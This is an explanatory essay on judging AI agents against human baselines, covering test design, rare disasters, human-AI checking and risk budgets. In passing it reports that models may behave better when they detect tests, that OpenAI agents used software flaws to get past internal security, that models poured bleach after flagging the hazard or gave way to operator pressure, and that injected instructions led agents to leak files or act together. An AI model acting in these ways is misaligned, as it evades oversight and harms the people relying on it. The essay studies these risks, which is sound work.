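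*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human comparison, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use. Developers must also disclose any difference between the human test and the AI's, or explain why they have no human comparison. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists another 2025 document devoted entirely to human baselines, *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared STREAM with three reports that leading developers had published in spring 2025, a few months before the standard came out, and found noticeable differences.

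An accounting firm might want to know whether an AI agent reconciles accounts as well as its staff do. To test both under the same conditions, it can draw accounts at random from last year's work and give both sides the same documents and software. The accountants should get their usual time and pay, because bored volunteers may not work as well as they normally do.

A comparison can be unfair even when both sides work under identical conditions. The doctors in the AMIE study had to treat actors by text chat, which AMIE always uses and few doctors do. The accountants should be free to phone a client if they normally would, and the agent should be free to send an email. Both sides need access to the same information, but they can get it in different ways.

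The number of people tested matters as much as the number of tasks, because testing a few experts on many cases measures those experts precisely but their profession only roughly. Suppose accountants make errors in 10% of accounts on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points between individuals. If a firm tests four accountants, their average will typically miss the true figure by 4/√4 = 2 points, even if each works through ten thousand accounts. With 25 accountants, the typical miss is 0.8 points.

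Finally, somebody has to grade the errors by how much harm they would do, without knowing who made them. On the scale Nori and colleagues describe, a diagnosis graded 3 would alter the patient's tests or prognosis, while one graded 1 "would likely lead to harmful care". The published accuracy counts both as wrong, so of two systems with the same score, one could be much more dangerous than the other.

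This is also normal practice in AI safety testing. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 tests and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the boundaries between levels.

### Rare disasters

An agent can have a lower error rate than people and still do far more damage. Suppose a clerk makes a mistake in 1% of tasks and each mistake costs $100, for an average of $1 per task. An agent makes that mistake half as often, but once in every 100,000 tasks it destroys records worth $10 million. Its ordinary mistakes cost an average of 50 cents per task, and the disasters add $100. A test of 1,000 tasks would include no disaster 99% of the time, so the agent would usually look twice as good as the clerk. Even a test of 100,000 tasks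 would include no disaster 37% of the time.

*Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that driverless cars were taking so long because AI researchers mostly measured average performance, while a car has to match people's worst-case performance. The essay estimates that American drivers have about one death per 100 million miles and make perhaps 100 decisions per mile, which gives one fatal failure in 10 billion decisions. The highest reliability it found for a language model was 99.997%, or roughly one failure in 33,000, from the safety organization Redwood Research.

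The conclusion about cars is out of date, because machines are clearly no longer several orders of magnitude behind human drivers. Waymo's cars had two fatal crashes in 271 million miles. At 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal crash in about 14 billion decisions, compared with about one in 4.5 billion for human drivers in comparable areas. Two crashes are too few to prove that Waymo is better.

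Part of the original gap arose because the comparison counted single bad outputs for the language model but deaths for the driver. As one reader of the essay pointed out, most bad decisions at the wheel do no harm because the driver corrects them a moment later, as when a car starts to drift toward the next lane. Waymo's car also checks and corrects itself many times a second, so its record, like the human one, reflects the performance of a whole system.

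The general argument has held up better than the example. Waymo spent years engineering a system for one task and needed hundreds of millions of miles of driving to measure the result. Few office agents have a comparable record, and many do a different mix of tasks every week.

Another reader of the essay pointed out that people also work within safeguards that developed in response to human mistakes. A bank might require a second signature on any transfer above $10,000, because a tired clerk's worst mistake is probably one big transfer to the wrong account. An agent that misreads its instructions could send 5,000 transfers of $9,000 in one morning, and none would need a second signature. The bank's low rate of disasters with human clerks was partly due to the signature rule, so the bank can't assume the same rate with an agent.

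Ordinary safety tests do little to find such failures in advance. Yu and colleagues judged that 170 of their 210 tests covered only risks that researchers already knew about and understood. Two looked for failures nobody had foreseen. The human baseline doesn't fill this gap, because it covers the disasters people cause, and an agent's worst disaster may be one that no person has ever caused.

### Errors that somebody provokes

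A crash rate is fairly stable because very few other drivers are trying to make the car crash. But anyone can write to an agent that reads email or web pages, and some people will hide instructions in the text to make it leak a file or pay a false invoice.

Yu and colleagues suggest estimating a model's failure rate by multiplying the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. Such requests made up 0.14% of a large sample of real chatbot use. The estimated failure rate therefore falls from 4.9% of these requests to 0.049 × 0.0014, or about one in 15,000, of all requests.

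That estimate applies to ordinary users. Someone who wants hateful text asks for nothing else, so the same model's failure rate per request rises to 4.9%. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.951^50, or about 92%. A person who learns from each refusal could do better, and once they find a wording that works, they can sell it to others.

People fall for tricks too, and companies already measure how often by sending their own staff fake phishing emails. An employer could send the same emails to an agent and compare the results, which would be a good test for those emails. The agent's result would go out of date faster, because a trick that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool the others. A fraudster who wants to fool 1,000 clerks has to find a story that works on many different people, some of whom will be suspicious and warn the rest.

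A more durable measure is the effort an attack takes. A company could pay skilled attackers for a fixed number of hours, report how long they needed to make the agent do something seriously harmful, and then run the same test on its staff. That time would still fall as attackers improved, but successful attacks wouldn't be obscured by averaging them with millions of honest requests.

### Work without an agreed score

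The clinic study in Boston shows why a single score is not enough to compare an AI agent with a person. AMIE's plans were about as safe as the staff's, but less practical and worse value. Two sensible clinics could disagree about whether AMIE did the job as well as a person, depending on how much each cares about practicality. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at the University of Edinburgh, made a related point about the simulation studies. According to The Decoder, Jacko thought many of the reported advantages were in "precision and completeness of plans" rather than in clear differences in clinical correctness.

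Graders may also reward the wrong things. AMIE tended to produce longer lists of possible diagnoses than the clinic's staff did, so Brodeur and colleagues cut both lists to the same length. They also used a language model to put all the treatment plans into the same format. This mostly hid who had written what, since graders then guessed the source correctly 59% of the time. But because graders saw only the reformatted plans, their grades may not reflect how clear or confusing the originals would have been to a nurse.

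When a machine may be better than the people who set the answers, scoring it against those answers can understate its accuracy. MIRA's tests counted a diagnosis as right if it matched the one in the patient's record. If the original doctor was wrong and MIRA was right, MIRA's diagnosis was counted as an error. The higher MIRA's true accuracy, the larger the share of its apparent errors these cases may make up.

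For essays, strategies or research plans, there may be no record to match. Evaluators can instead show experts two pieces of work, without saying who wrote which, and count which they prefer. But this measures only preference, and a persuasive plan with a hidden mistake could win. Whether the plans succeed would be better evidence, but finding out may take years, and by then the company will have replaced the agent.

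### An agent with the wrong aim

An error is a failure to do what one is trying to do. A bookkeeper who steals from an employer may add up every column correctly, and an error rate based on those sums would make the thief look like a good employee. Similarly, an AI model pursuing an aim its developers didn't intend might do excellent work for as long as good work serves that aim.

Testing more tasks doesn't solve this, because the 3/n rule assumes that the tested tasks are a fair sample of the real ones. If a model can detect when it is being tested and behaves better then, even a million tests without a failure show only how it behaves in tests. Drivers also slow down when they see a police car, but insurers can count the crashes that happen when no police are around. But with a model that behaves well until it gets a rare opportunity to do great harm, the first failure to count may be the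 catastrophe that the test was supposed to prevent.

Current evidence on how AI agents compare with people is mostly indirect. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned aims in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

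This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. A more capable model usually makes fewer mistakes, so it does better against the human baseline, but it is also better able to carry out a harmful plan if it has one. A buyer who looks only at the error rate would see steady progress and would miss that METR's main reason for thinking the model safe was disappearing.

People can have bad aims too. Readers of *Humans are very reliable agents* raised this in 2022 with the example of pilots who crash on purpose. A reply in the essay's defense was that murder is more like misalignment than error, and that even this is very rare among pilots, with eight suspected cases on commercial flights in fifty years, out of about a billion flights. Airlines can't prove that any particular pilot is sane and honest, but passengers fly anyway. It would be a double standard to demand such proof from an AI agent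 before letting it do anything.

The billion flights are reassuring because many different pilots flew them. If one pilot secretly wants to crash, that is almost no evidence about the others. A billion tasks done by copies of one AI model are closer to a billion tasks done by one person. They are strong evidence of how the model handles situations that have come up, but only weak evidence of what it would do in a new one.

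Employers also know a lot about why people go wrong. They expect greed, resentment and despair, and they have audits, criminal penalties and colleagues who notice odd behavior. Reed and colleagues argue that agents are less predictable than employees because they don't reach decisions the way people do, and that an agent's explanation of a decision need not reflect how it reached it. People's explanations of themselves are often unreliable too, so that difference is one of degree. The unpredictability is more serious. Hochstein gives the example of OpenAI agents that used unknown software flaws to get past internal security to finish their work. A colleague who did that would seem unreasonable, and most managers would never have thought to forbid it.

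So the reply answers anyone who wants certainty about an agent's aims. It also supports using agents where a bad aim could do only limited damage, much as a shop trusts a new cashier with one till. But it doesn't support giving an agent great power just because the agent makes fewer mistakes than people. We don't give people great power on that basis either. For example, launching an American nuclear missile takes more than one officer, however good each officer's record is.

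## Should an agent be judged alone or together with the people around it?

An AI model that misses many hazards can still make a workplace safer if it catches some that people miss. A dispute over LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models understand laboratory safety, is mainly about whether to judge a model by its own score or by its effect on the whole workplace.

Yujun Zhou and colleagues published the test in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. It has 765 multiple-choice questions based on US workplace safety rules and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. The scenarios include 3,128 open-ended questions in which a model must identify hazards or predict the consequences of an unsafe action. Many of the 19 models tested did well on the multiple-choice questions, but none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models were unsafe to deploy, particularly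 for designing experiments and running them autonomously. Current models would probably score higher, since those tested date from 2025 or earlier.

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Nelu Radpour of Florida State University replied that a model should be judged by how much safer a laboratory becomes when the model checks people's work. Radpour uses the "Swiss cheese" picture of accidents, in which every safeguard has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. A researcher who is careful in the morning may overlook a hazard at night, but a model doesn't get tired. A fixed 70% threshold doesn't account for this, because a score doesn't show whether the model catches the same hazards as the staff or different ones.

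### How many hazards would both miss?

Suppose a person misses 20% of hazards and a model that would barely reach the threshold misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the model also misses 30% of the hazards that the person misses, so the laboratory's missed hazards fall from 20 in every 100 to six (0.20 × 0.30 = 6%). For a night-shift researcher who misses half of all hazards, Radpour calculates a drop from 50 to 15. These human miss rates are assumptions, not measurements.

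Independence is the weakest assumption. Radpour is right that a model doesn't share people's lapses of attention, but people also miss hazards that are simply hard to notice, such as a build-up of static electricity, and a model may well miss those too. If *h* and *m* are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between misses, the share that both miss is:

*hm* + *ρ*√(*h*(1 − *h*) × *m*(1 − *m*))

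With a correlation of 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.06 + 0.3 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 11.5%. The model then prevents 8.5 missed hazards per 100 instead of 14. At a correlation of about 0.76, the highest possible with these miss rates, it would prevent none.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), 136 people and four AI models tried to tell real photographs of things like damaged goods and receipts from AI-generated fakes. People's correct answers correlated with each model's at 0.26 to 0.34, probably largely because some fakes were better than others. People missed 7% of the fakes from the easiest image generator and about 52% from the hardest, while the models missed 2% and 94% on average. Even if people and models erred independently on images from the same generator, the differences between the six generators would produce a correlation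 of about 0.25.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gave 416 people and several models 3,957 questions from tasks such as detecting deception and recognizing unsafe plans. It found a somewhat higher correlation between human and model errors, 0.41. At that correlation, the laboratory would miss 13.5% of hazards.

The correlation between two AI models from different companies was 0.60. If the laboratory's first checker were another model with the person's 20% miss rate, both checkers would miss 17%, so the second check would catch very little that the first missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more errors in common, so better models won't necessarily make better checks on each other. A person can therefore be a more useful second checker than another model of equal accuracy.

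### What if people relax?

A person who knows that a model is also checking may check less thoroughly. The discussion so far has assumed that they check just as carefully as they would alone.

The hazards the model misses matter most here because only the person can still catch them. If the person misses a share *q* of those, both miss 0.30 × *q* of all hazards. This equals the laboratory's original 20% miss rate when *q* is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 67%.

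If the person's and the model's errors are independent, *q* equals the person's overall miss rate, which would have to rise from 20% to 67% before the model did net harm. Correlation between their errors makes that margin much smaller. At a correlation of 0.3, the person misses 38% of the hazards the model misses, even before becoming less careful. If the correlation stays the same, the person's overall miss rate has to rise only to about 44% to cancel the model's benefit.

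In some experiments, people have gone past the break-even point. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

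This table applies those error rates to the hypothetical laboratory:

| | Share of the model's missed hazards that the person also misses | Share of all hazards missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| No model | | 20% |
| Independent errors | 20% | 6% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 38% | 11.5% |
| Person errs as often as the very experienced readers | 54.5% | 16% |
| Break-even | 67% | 20% |
| Person errs as often as the inexperienced readers | 80% | 24% |

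The last row probably overstates the danger, because a wrong rating points a radiologist to the wrong answer, while a model that misses a hazard may just give no warning. A model that reports "no hazards found" is closer to the mammogram study. Another worry is that inexperienced staff, who have the most to gain from a second check, were the most easily misled.

Shi and colleagues ran a closer test of hazard spotting, in which people judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Groups of three caught 89.7% of the unsafe plans in the detailed set without help, and 81.2% and 84.9% with two kinds of AI assistance. Across all the tasks, one of these methods barely changed people's overall accuracy, but on questions the model got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6% with help and 36.7% without. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not have caused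 the whole difference. If these results carry over to laboratories, AI assistance would make human reviewers less accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong, which are the cases where the laboratory needs them.

A simple precaution is to have people finish their own inspection before they see the model's, so that its answer doesn't influence theirs. They may still hurry because they know another check is coming. A laboratory could measure the problem by planting harmless fake hazards, telling the model to ignore them, and counting how many the staff find.

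### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. It measures differences in standard deviations to combine tests with different scoring systems. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

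Radpour uses this study to support two claims. The average result supports the first, that the purpose of adding AI is to do better than "the human alone". The second is that research consistently indicates combinations may outperform either people or AI alone. That is possible, but Vaccaro and colleagues found the opposite on average.

The detailed results are more favorable to Radpour's main example. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination outperformed the people alone by 0.46. A researcher who catches 80% of hazards, working with a model that catches 70%, fits this case. When the AI was more accurate, as it would be with the tired researcher who catches only 50%, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. So the tired researcher would probably do better with the model than without it, but might not reach the model's 70%, let alone the 85% that Radpour projects.

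Two of the experiments provide a direct check on the multiplication. In one, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%. If the pair failed only when both were wrong, and their errors were independent, they would be right 95% of the time. They were right 90% of the time, still better than either alone. In the other, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI again had 73%. The same calculation predicts 88%, but the pair was right only 69% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI.

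Hazard checks might match the calculation more closely than hotel reviews did, because a researcher who gets a warning can stop and look, whereas someone judging a review has to choose between two answers. But the calculation assumes that people act on every correct warning, and they don't always use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone.

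Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and pool 420 papers on generative AI, with only small human audits of the work. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That fits the idea of a separate safety check, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the association may not be causal.

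Radpour is probably right that people working with an imperfect model can make a laboratory safer than people working alone, but the gain is likely to be well below the estimate from multiplying their miss rates. Where the model is clearly better than the staff, letting a person overrule it may reduce accuracy.

### Agents that act

The argument for a second check applies to an agent that warns people, but not to one that does the work. A warning system can make people careless or waste their time, but it can't spill chemicals. An agent that mixes chemicals can create new hazards, which the joint-miss calculation leaves out because it starts from a fixed set of hazards.

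Suppose a laboratory has 100 hazards a month, and a warning agent cuts the number missed from 20 to 11.5. The laboratory then also lets the agent carry out 1,000 steps a month, and 2% of them create a new hazard. Unless people catch at least 12 of these 20 new hazards, the laboratory is worse off than it was without the agent.

Zhou and colleagues were most worried about models that design and run experiments, while Radpour defends models that check people's work. Both could be right, because a model that catches two-thirds of hazards might be useful for checking people's work but far too unreliable to run experiments itself.

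A model's ability to notice a hazard also doesn't guarantee that it will avoid causing one. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks, four of them adapted from LabSafety Bench. Each task paired an ordinary instruction with a hidden danger. In one, the instruction was to empty leftovers into a waste beaker, but one leftover was bleach and the beaker contained acid. The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of trials when asked in chat what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm.

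The increase came entirely from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 73% of all unsafe trials, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, recognized that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, so it would have scored well on a test of hazard identification. It decided to mention the hazard in its final report and then poured the bleach.

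The people around an agent can also make it more dangerous. Whenever a model refused a dangerous instruction, a simulated operator urged it to comply up to three times, starting with a reassurance that everything was fine. In 220 trials where Claude Fable 5.2 controlled a robot step by step, it followed the original instruction in 2 and gave way to the operator in 54 more. It was therefore unsafe 1% of the time when judged alone and 25% of the time when judged with an insistent colleague. The two GPT models never gave way. Alt compared models with each other and not with technicians, so the results don't show how often a junior employee would give way to the same pressure.

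### The cost of false alarms

Radpour calls a false alarm "an operational friction" and a missed hazard a catastrophe. One false alarm usually does less harm than one missed hazard, but false alarms can be far more common.

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 steps in a laboratory are hazardous. The model catches seven of them and raises false alarms on 10% of the 990 safe steps, or 99 times, so about one warning in 15 is correct. If each warning stops work for five minutes, the laboratory loses almost nine hours. If the correlation between the model's misses and the person's is 0.3, the model catches only 0.85 hazards that the person would have missed. The laboratory therefore loses about ten hours for each extra hazard caught.

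People who get 14 false warnings for every real one will start to dismiss the warnings. If they dismiss half without looking, they lose half of the model's benefit. If they have also become less careful because they rely on the model, the laboratory could easily end up less safe than before.

In other kinds of work, a false alarm harms someone directly. The people in *Can You Trust What You See?* called 35.8% of the real photographs fake, while the four models never made that mistake. An insurer that rejected every photograph flagged by either a person or a model would catch more fakes, but it would also reject more than a third of the genuine photographs, harming honest customers with real damage such as a flooded kitchen.

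Cautious agents have a similar problem. GPT-6 Astra was among the safest models in Alt's tests, but it left 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished when it controlled a robot. The simulator caused some of these failures, and in others the model stopped to ask a sensible question, such as whether it could empty a beaker into the sink.

The number of false alarms worth accepting depends on what the real ones prevent. Ten hours of lost work is little to give up to prevent an explosion, but a lot to catch a missing label. A laboratory could therefore set the model to warn about fire, explosions and toxic gas even on weak evidence, and to save less serious problems for a list at the end of the day.

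## How does a risk budget work?

To set up a risk budget, an organization has to:

1. choose which harms count
2. set a total for a period, such as a month
3. weight the harms by severity, so that they can be added up
4. divide the total among the system's uses
5. count the harms as they happen
6. act at fixed levels of spending, such as a warning at 80% of the budget and a stop at 100%.

### Setting the total

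Safety regulators set limits like this long before AI. The simplest is a numerical ceiling. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

The ceilings vary widely between industries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances accept a yearly chance of one in a million. Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations set the limit at one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and they could find a precedent for almost any number in a range this wide.

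Another rule is that a new system must be at least as good as the one it replaces. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) lists this rule as GAMAB ("generally at least as good as"). Judging AI agents against human performance applies the same idea, with people as the existing system. Regulators then don't have to decide in the abstract how many deaths are acceptable, but the rule permits whatever level of harm people had got used to.

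The third rule is to make the risk *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP, a standard that goes back to a 1974 British law. An operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. A safeguard that costs $10,000 and prevents $8,000 of harm would probably still be required, while one that costs $1 million to prevent the same harm would not. Critics call the rule vague because nobody has said exactly when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

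Regulators often combine ALARP with ceilings. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The same arrangement could apply to an AI agent, with the human error rate as the ceiling and a duty to reduce errors further where reasonably practicable.

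### Error budgets in software

Google uses *error budgets* to manage the reliability of its online services. Its *Embracing Risk* argues that 100% reliability is the wrong target, because users reach a service through phones and networks that fail more often than the service does. Each improvement in reliability can also cost 100 times as much as the one before.

A service with a target of 99.9% availability may be down 0.1% of the time. Over 30 days, that is 30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes, the figure in Google's *Availability Table*. Large services usually count failed requests instead of minutes. With the same 99.9% target, a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may return 1,000 errors.

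*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) requires a team whose service overspends its error budget to halt all changes and new releases, except for urgent fixes and security repairs, until the service is back within its target. If one incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must investigate it and fix the root cause. Google Cloud describes a more gradual response to a severe outage with no obvious cause, in which engineers investigate for a week, then pause new features only if they still can't explain the outage.

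Exceeding the budget stops the releases but leaves the service running. This makes sense because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages. An AI agent also makes mistakes when nobody has changed anything. Freezing its software wouldn't reduce the rate of those mistakes, so a budget for an agent has to restrict what the agent may do.

A count of failed requests also doesn't measure severity. Google gives the example of an address book that sometimes fails to load profile pictures, and one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Both faults might produce the same number of errors, but Google would consider taking the whole service down for the second.

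### A failure budget for language models

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, an August paper by an independent researcher, proposes a "failure budget" that does include severity. A critical failure counts as 3 points, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The share of the budget used is

U = 100% × (points ÷ thousands of requests) ÷ B,

where B is the limit for that type of use. The last column of this table follows from Bajaj's weights and limits:

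| Type of use | Limit (points per 1,000 requests) | Critical failures allowed, if there are no others |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical, such as medical triage | 1 | 1 in 3,000 requests |
| Customer-facing, such as a service chatbot | 5 | 1 in 600 |
| Internal, such as document search | 20 | 1 in 150 |
| Experimental | 100 | 1 in 30 |

A system is "healthy" below 50% of the budget, "elevated" up to 80%, "warning" up to 100%, and "breached" above that. Bajaj doesn't say what an operator must do at each level.

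Bajaj gives little justification for the numbers. In one paragraph, Bajaj claims that a 0.1% rate of *undetected* failures in decision-critical uses is consistent with the Basel banking rules and a British consumer-protection standard. But the budget counts observed failures. For the Basel requirement, Bajaj cites an EU regulation on the resilience of financial firms' computer systems rather than a Basel document. Bajaj gives no reason for the limits of 5, 20 and 100, or for the weights.

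The weights are the bigger problem. A critical failure counts as only six low-severity ones, so a triage system that handles 100,000 patients a month could make 33 critical errors and stay within its limit. A hospital would want to know how many critical errors its nurses make before accepting that limit.

Bajaj's worked example also contains an arithmetic mistake. A credit system handles 100,000 requests and has one critical and one high-severity failure, which total 5 points. By the formula, it has used 5 ÷ 100 ÷ 1 = 5% of its budget and is healthy. The paper prints 50% and "warning", although 50% would only be "elevated" on its own scale. The general design is still useful, especially the advice to set the limit before choosing a model, but an organization should work out its own numbers.

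### A budget for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to process its 10,000 monthly refunds. All figures in this example are assumptions. The shop first has auditors recheck 5,000 randomly chosen refunds that its staff processed. They find 100 minor errors, such as a payment that is off by a few dollars, and 10 serious ones, such as refusing a customer who was owed $400. The managers decide that a serious error is as bad as 10 minor ones, so they count 1 point for each minor error and 10 for each serious one. The staff's errors therefore total 200 points per 5,000 refunds, or 400 points a month.

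Ten serious errors are too few to measure the staff's error rate precisely. The 95% interval for a count of 10 is about 4.8 to 18.4, so the staff's true level could be about 300 to 570 points a month. The shop sets the agent's budget at 300, the bottom of that range, to be fairly sure the agent does no more harm than the staff did.

At 240 points, or 80% of the budget, a person starts checking every refund above $100. At 300 points, the agent may only draft refunds for the rest of the month, and staff must approve them.

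These levels work well if the agent is clearly better than the staff. An agent with half the staff's error rate would average 200 points a month. By chance, it would pass the warning level in about one month in nine and the stop level in about one month in 300. An agent no better than the staff would average 400 points and reach the stop level in nearly 99% of months, usually in the fourth week.

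The same budget would be much less reliable for a shop a tenth of the size, with 1,000 refunds and 30 points a month. Three serious errors would use up the budget. The good agent would exceed the budget about one month in six, and the agent no better than the staff would stay within it more than one month in four. A small shop should count points over a longer period, though it would then take longer to catch a bad agent.

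The shop might also split its budget, with 200 points for clothing and 100 for electronics. If clothing used 120 and electronics 170, the total of 290 would be within the overall budget of 300, even though electronics had exceeded its share by 70%. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes dividing an AI system's risk budget among its data, hardware and models, and warns that one part's unused budget can offset another's excess in this way.

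Sometimes that flexibility is useful. US regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. A launch with a debris risk of 60 in a million and almost no other danger would have failed the old rule but passes the new one. This seems reasonable when the same people face all the dangers. It is harder to defend when different people bear the risks, as when electronics customers lose money because clothing customers were lucky.

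### Why a low error rate is not enough

The refund agent is cheap to run, so the shop might begin offering refunds for late deliveries and receive 100,000 requests a month. At half the staff's error rate and ten times their volume, the agent would cause five times as much harm, or 2,000 points a month instead of 400. A fixed budget of 300 points would run out on the fifth day. But the agent would never reach a limit of 30 points per 1,000 refunds, because the allowance would grow to 3,000 points. Bajaj's formula also allows more total harm as volume grows, since it divides by the number of requests.

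The better limit depends on what the extra work replaces. Extra robotaxi miles can replace human driving, but the late-delivery refunds don't replace anything the staff used to do. The benefits of those refunds may well justify a bigger budget, but the shop should have to decide that, and a limit that grows automatically with volume lets it avoid the decision.

Growth can also bring new kinds of error. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands to more cities, its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle. An error rate measured in the first few cities may therefore be lower than the rate in later ones.

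### Harms that are rare or hidden

A budget works for refunds because errors are common enough to count. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take too long to check by counting failures. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need over 300 years to fly a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 1,000 years without such a failure to show that it met the limit.

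Aircraft makers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and how those failures can combine. Nobody can yet do this for a language model, which isn't made of separate parts with known failure rates. A company can count near misses, such as when an agent tries to delete live data and a safeguard blocks it. That gives an earlier warning, but the company still has to guess how many near misses there are for each disaster.

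Other harms are common but go unnoticed. A customer who receives $40 too little will probably complain, while one who receives $40 too much may keep quiet. If the shop counted staff errors by audit but the agent's errors by complaints, the agent would look better than it was. Both counts have to come from random audits. These audits take a lot of work, because a check of 500 of the good agent's refunds would find a serious error only about every other month.

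Bajaj collected 36 public incidents involving AI systems and found that 19 of them, or 53%, had set off no alert and were discovered later through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. We can't infer from this what share of ordinary errors go unnoticed, because the collection contains mostly serious incidents and leaves out any that nobody found. But it is a good reason not to assume that a system has used none of its risk budget just because there have been no alerts.

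### Spending the budget because it is there

Google treats its reliability target as both a minimum and a maximum. Its engineers want to beat the target, "but not by much", because extra reliability takes time away from new features. A team with 30 minutes of allowed downtime left can try a risky release.

That is sensible for a website but a bad way to manage injuries. If a hospital budgets for ten medication injuries in a year and has had eight by late December, it shouldn't relax its checks for the last week. ALARP prevents this by requiring cheap improvements even when the risk is below the ceiling.

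Another remedy is to lower the budget every year, on a schedule fixed several years ahead. If each year's budget depended on the previous year's result instead, a company that did unusually well would get a tighter budget the next year, so it might decide not to improve as much as it could.

### When many copies fail together

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any day. If they fail independently, about one fails each day, and ten or more almost never do. If they all share the same fault, there will probably be no failures for years, and then all 1,000 will fail on one day. Both cases average one failure a day. A budget of ten failures a day would easily cover the first case, but the second would exceed it a hundredfold. Failures with a shared cause are called *common-cause failures*, and they matter more for AI agents than for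 people because the agents are often copies of one model.

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a milder version. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company was willing to risk $250,000 a day. A price alert then gave them all a reason to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, but the total at risk averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With 1,000 agents and the same limit, the total was 48 times the limit.

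Mohammadi proposes a shared account that charges each order for its likely loss before the order goes through and refuses any order that would take the total over the limit. With accurate charges, this kept all 300 simulated runs within the limit, though it refused 86% of the orders during the rush. Halting the agents once losses appeared was less effective. When losses were slow to appear, the total still reached 2.2 times the limit.

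The account works only if its charges reflect the actual risk. When Mohammadi halved the charges, 32% of runs went over the limit. When the event that triggered the buying also made the orders harder to reverse, 59% of runs went over, while the account still showed them as safe. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but there is some evidence that agents do act together. In public test records that Mohammadi analyzed, a malicious instruction planted where many agents would read it led 84% of them, on average, to take the same outside action.

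A failure can use up the whole risk budget before anyone can react. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) uses this example to argue for limiting the damage a failure can do as well as how often failures happen. At that average pace, an automatic stop after five minutes would have held the loss to about $49 million, while a monthly review would have come too late to reduce it.

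### The San Francisco power cut

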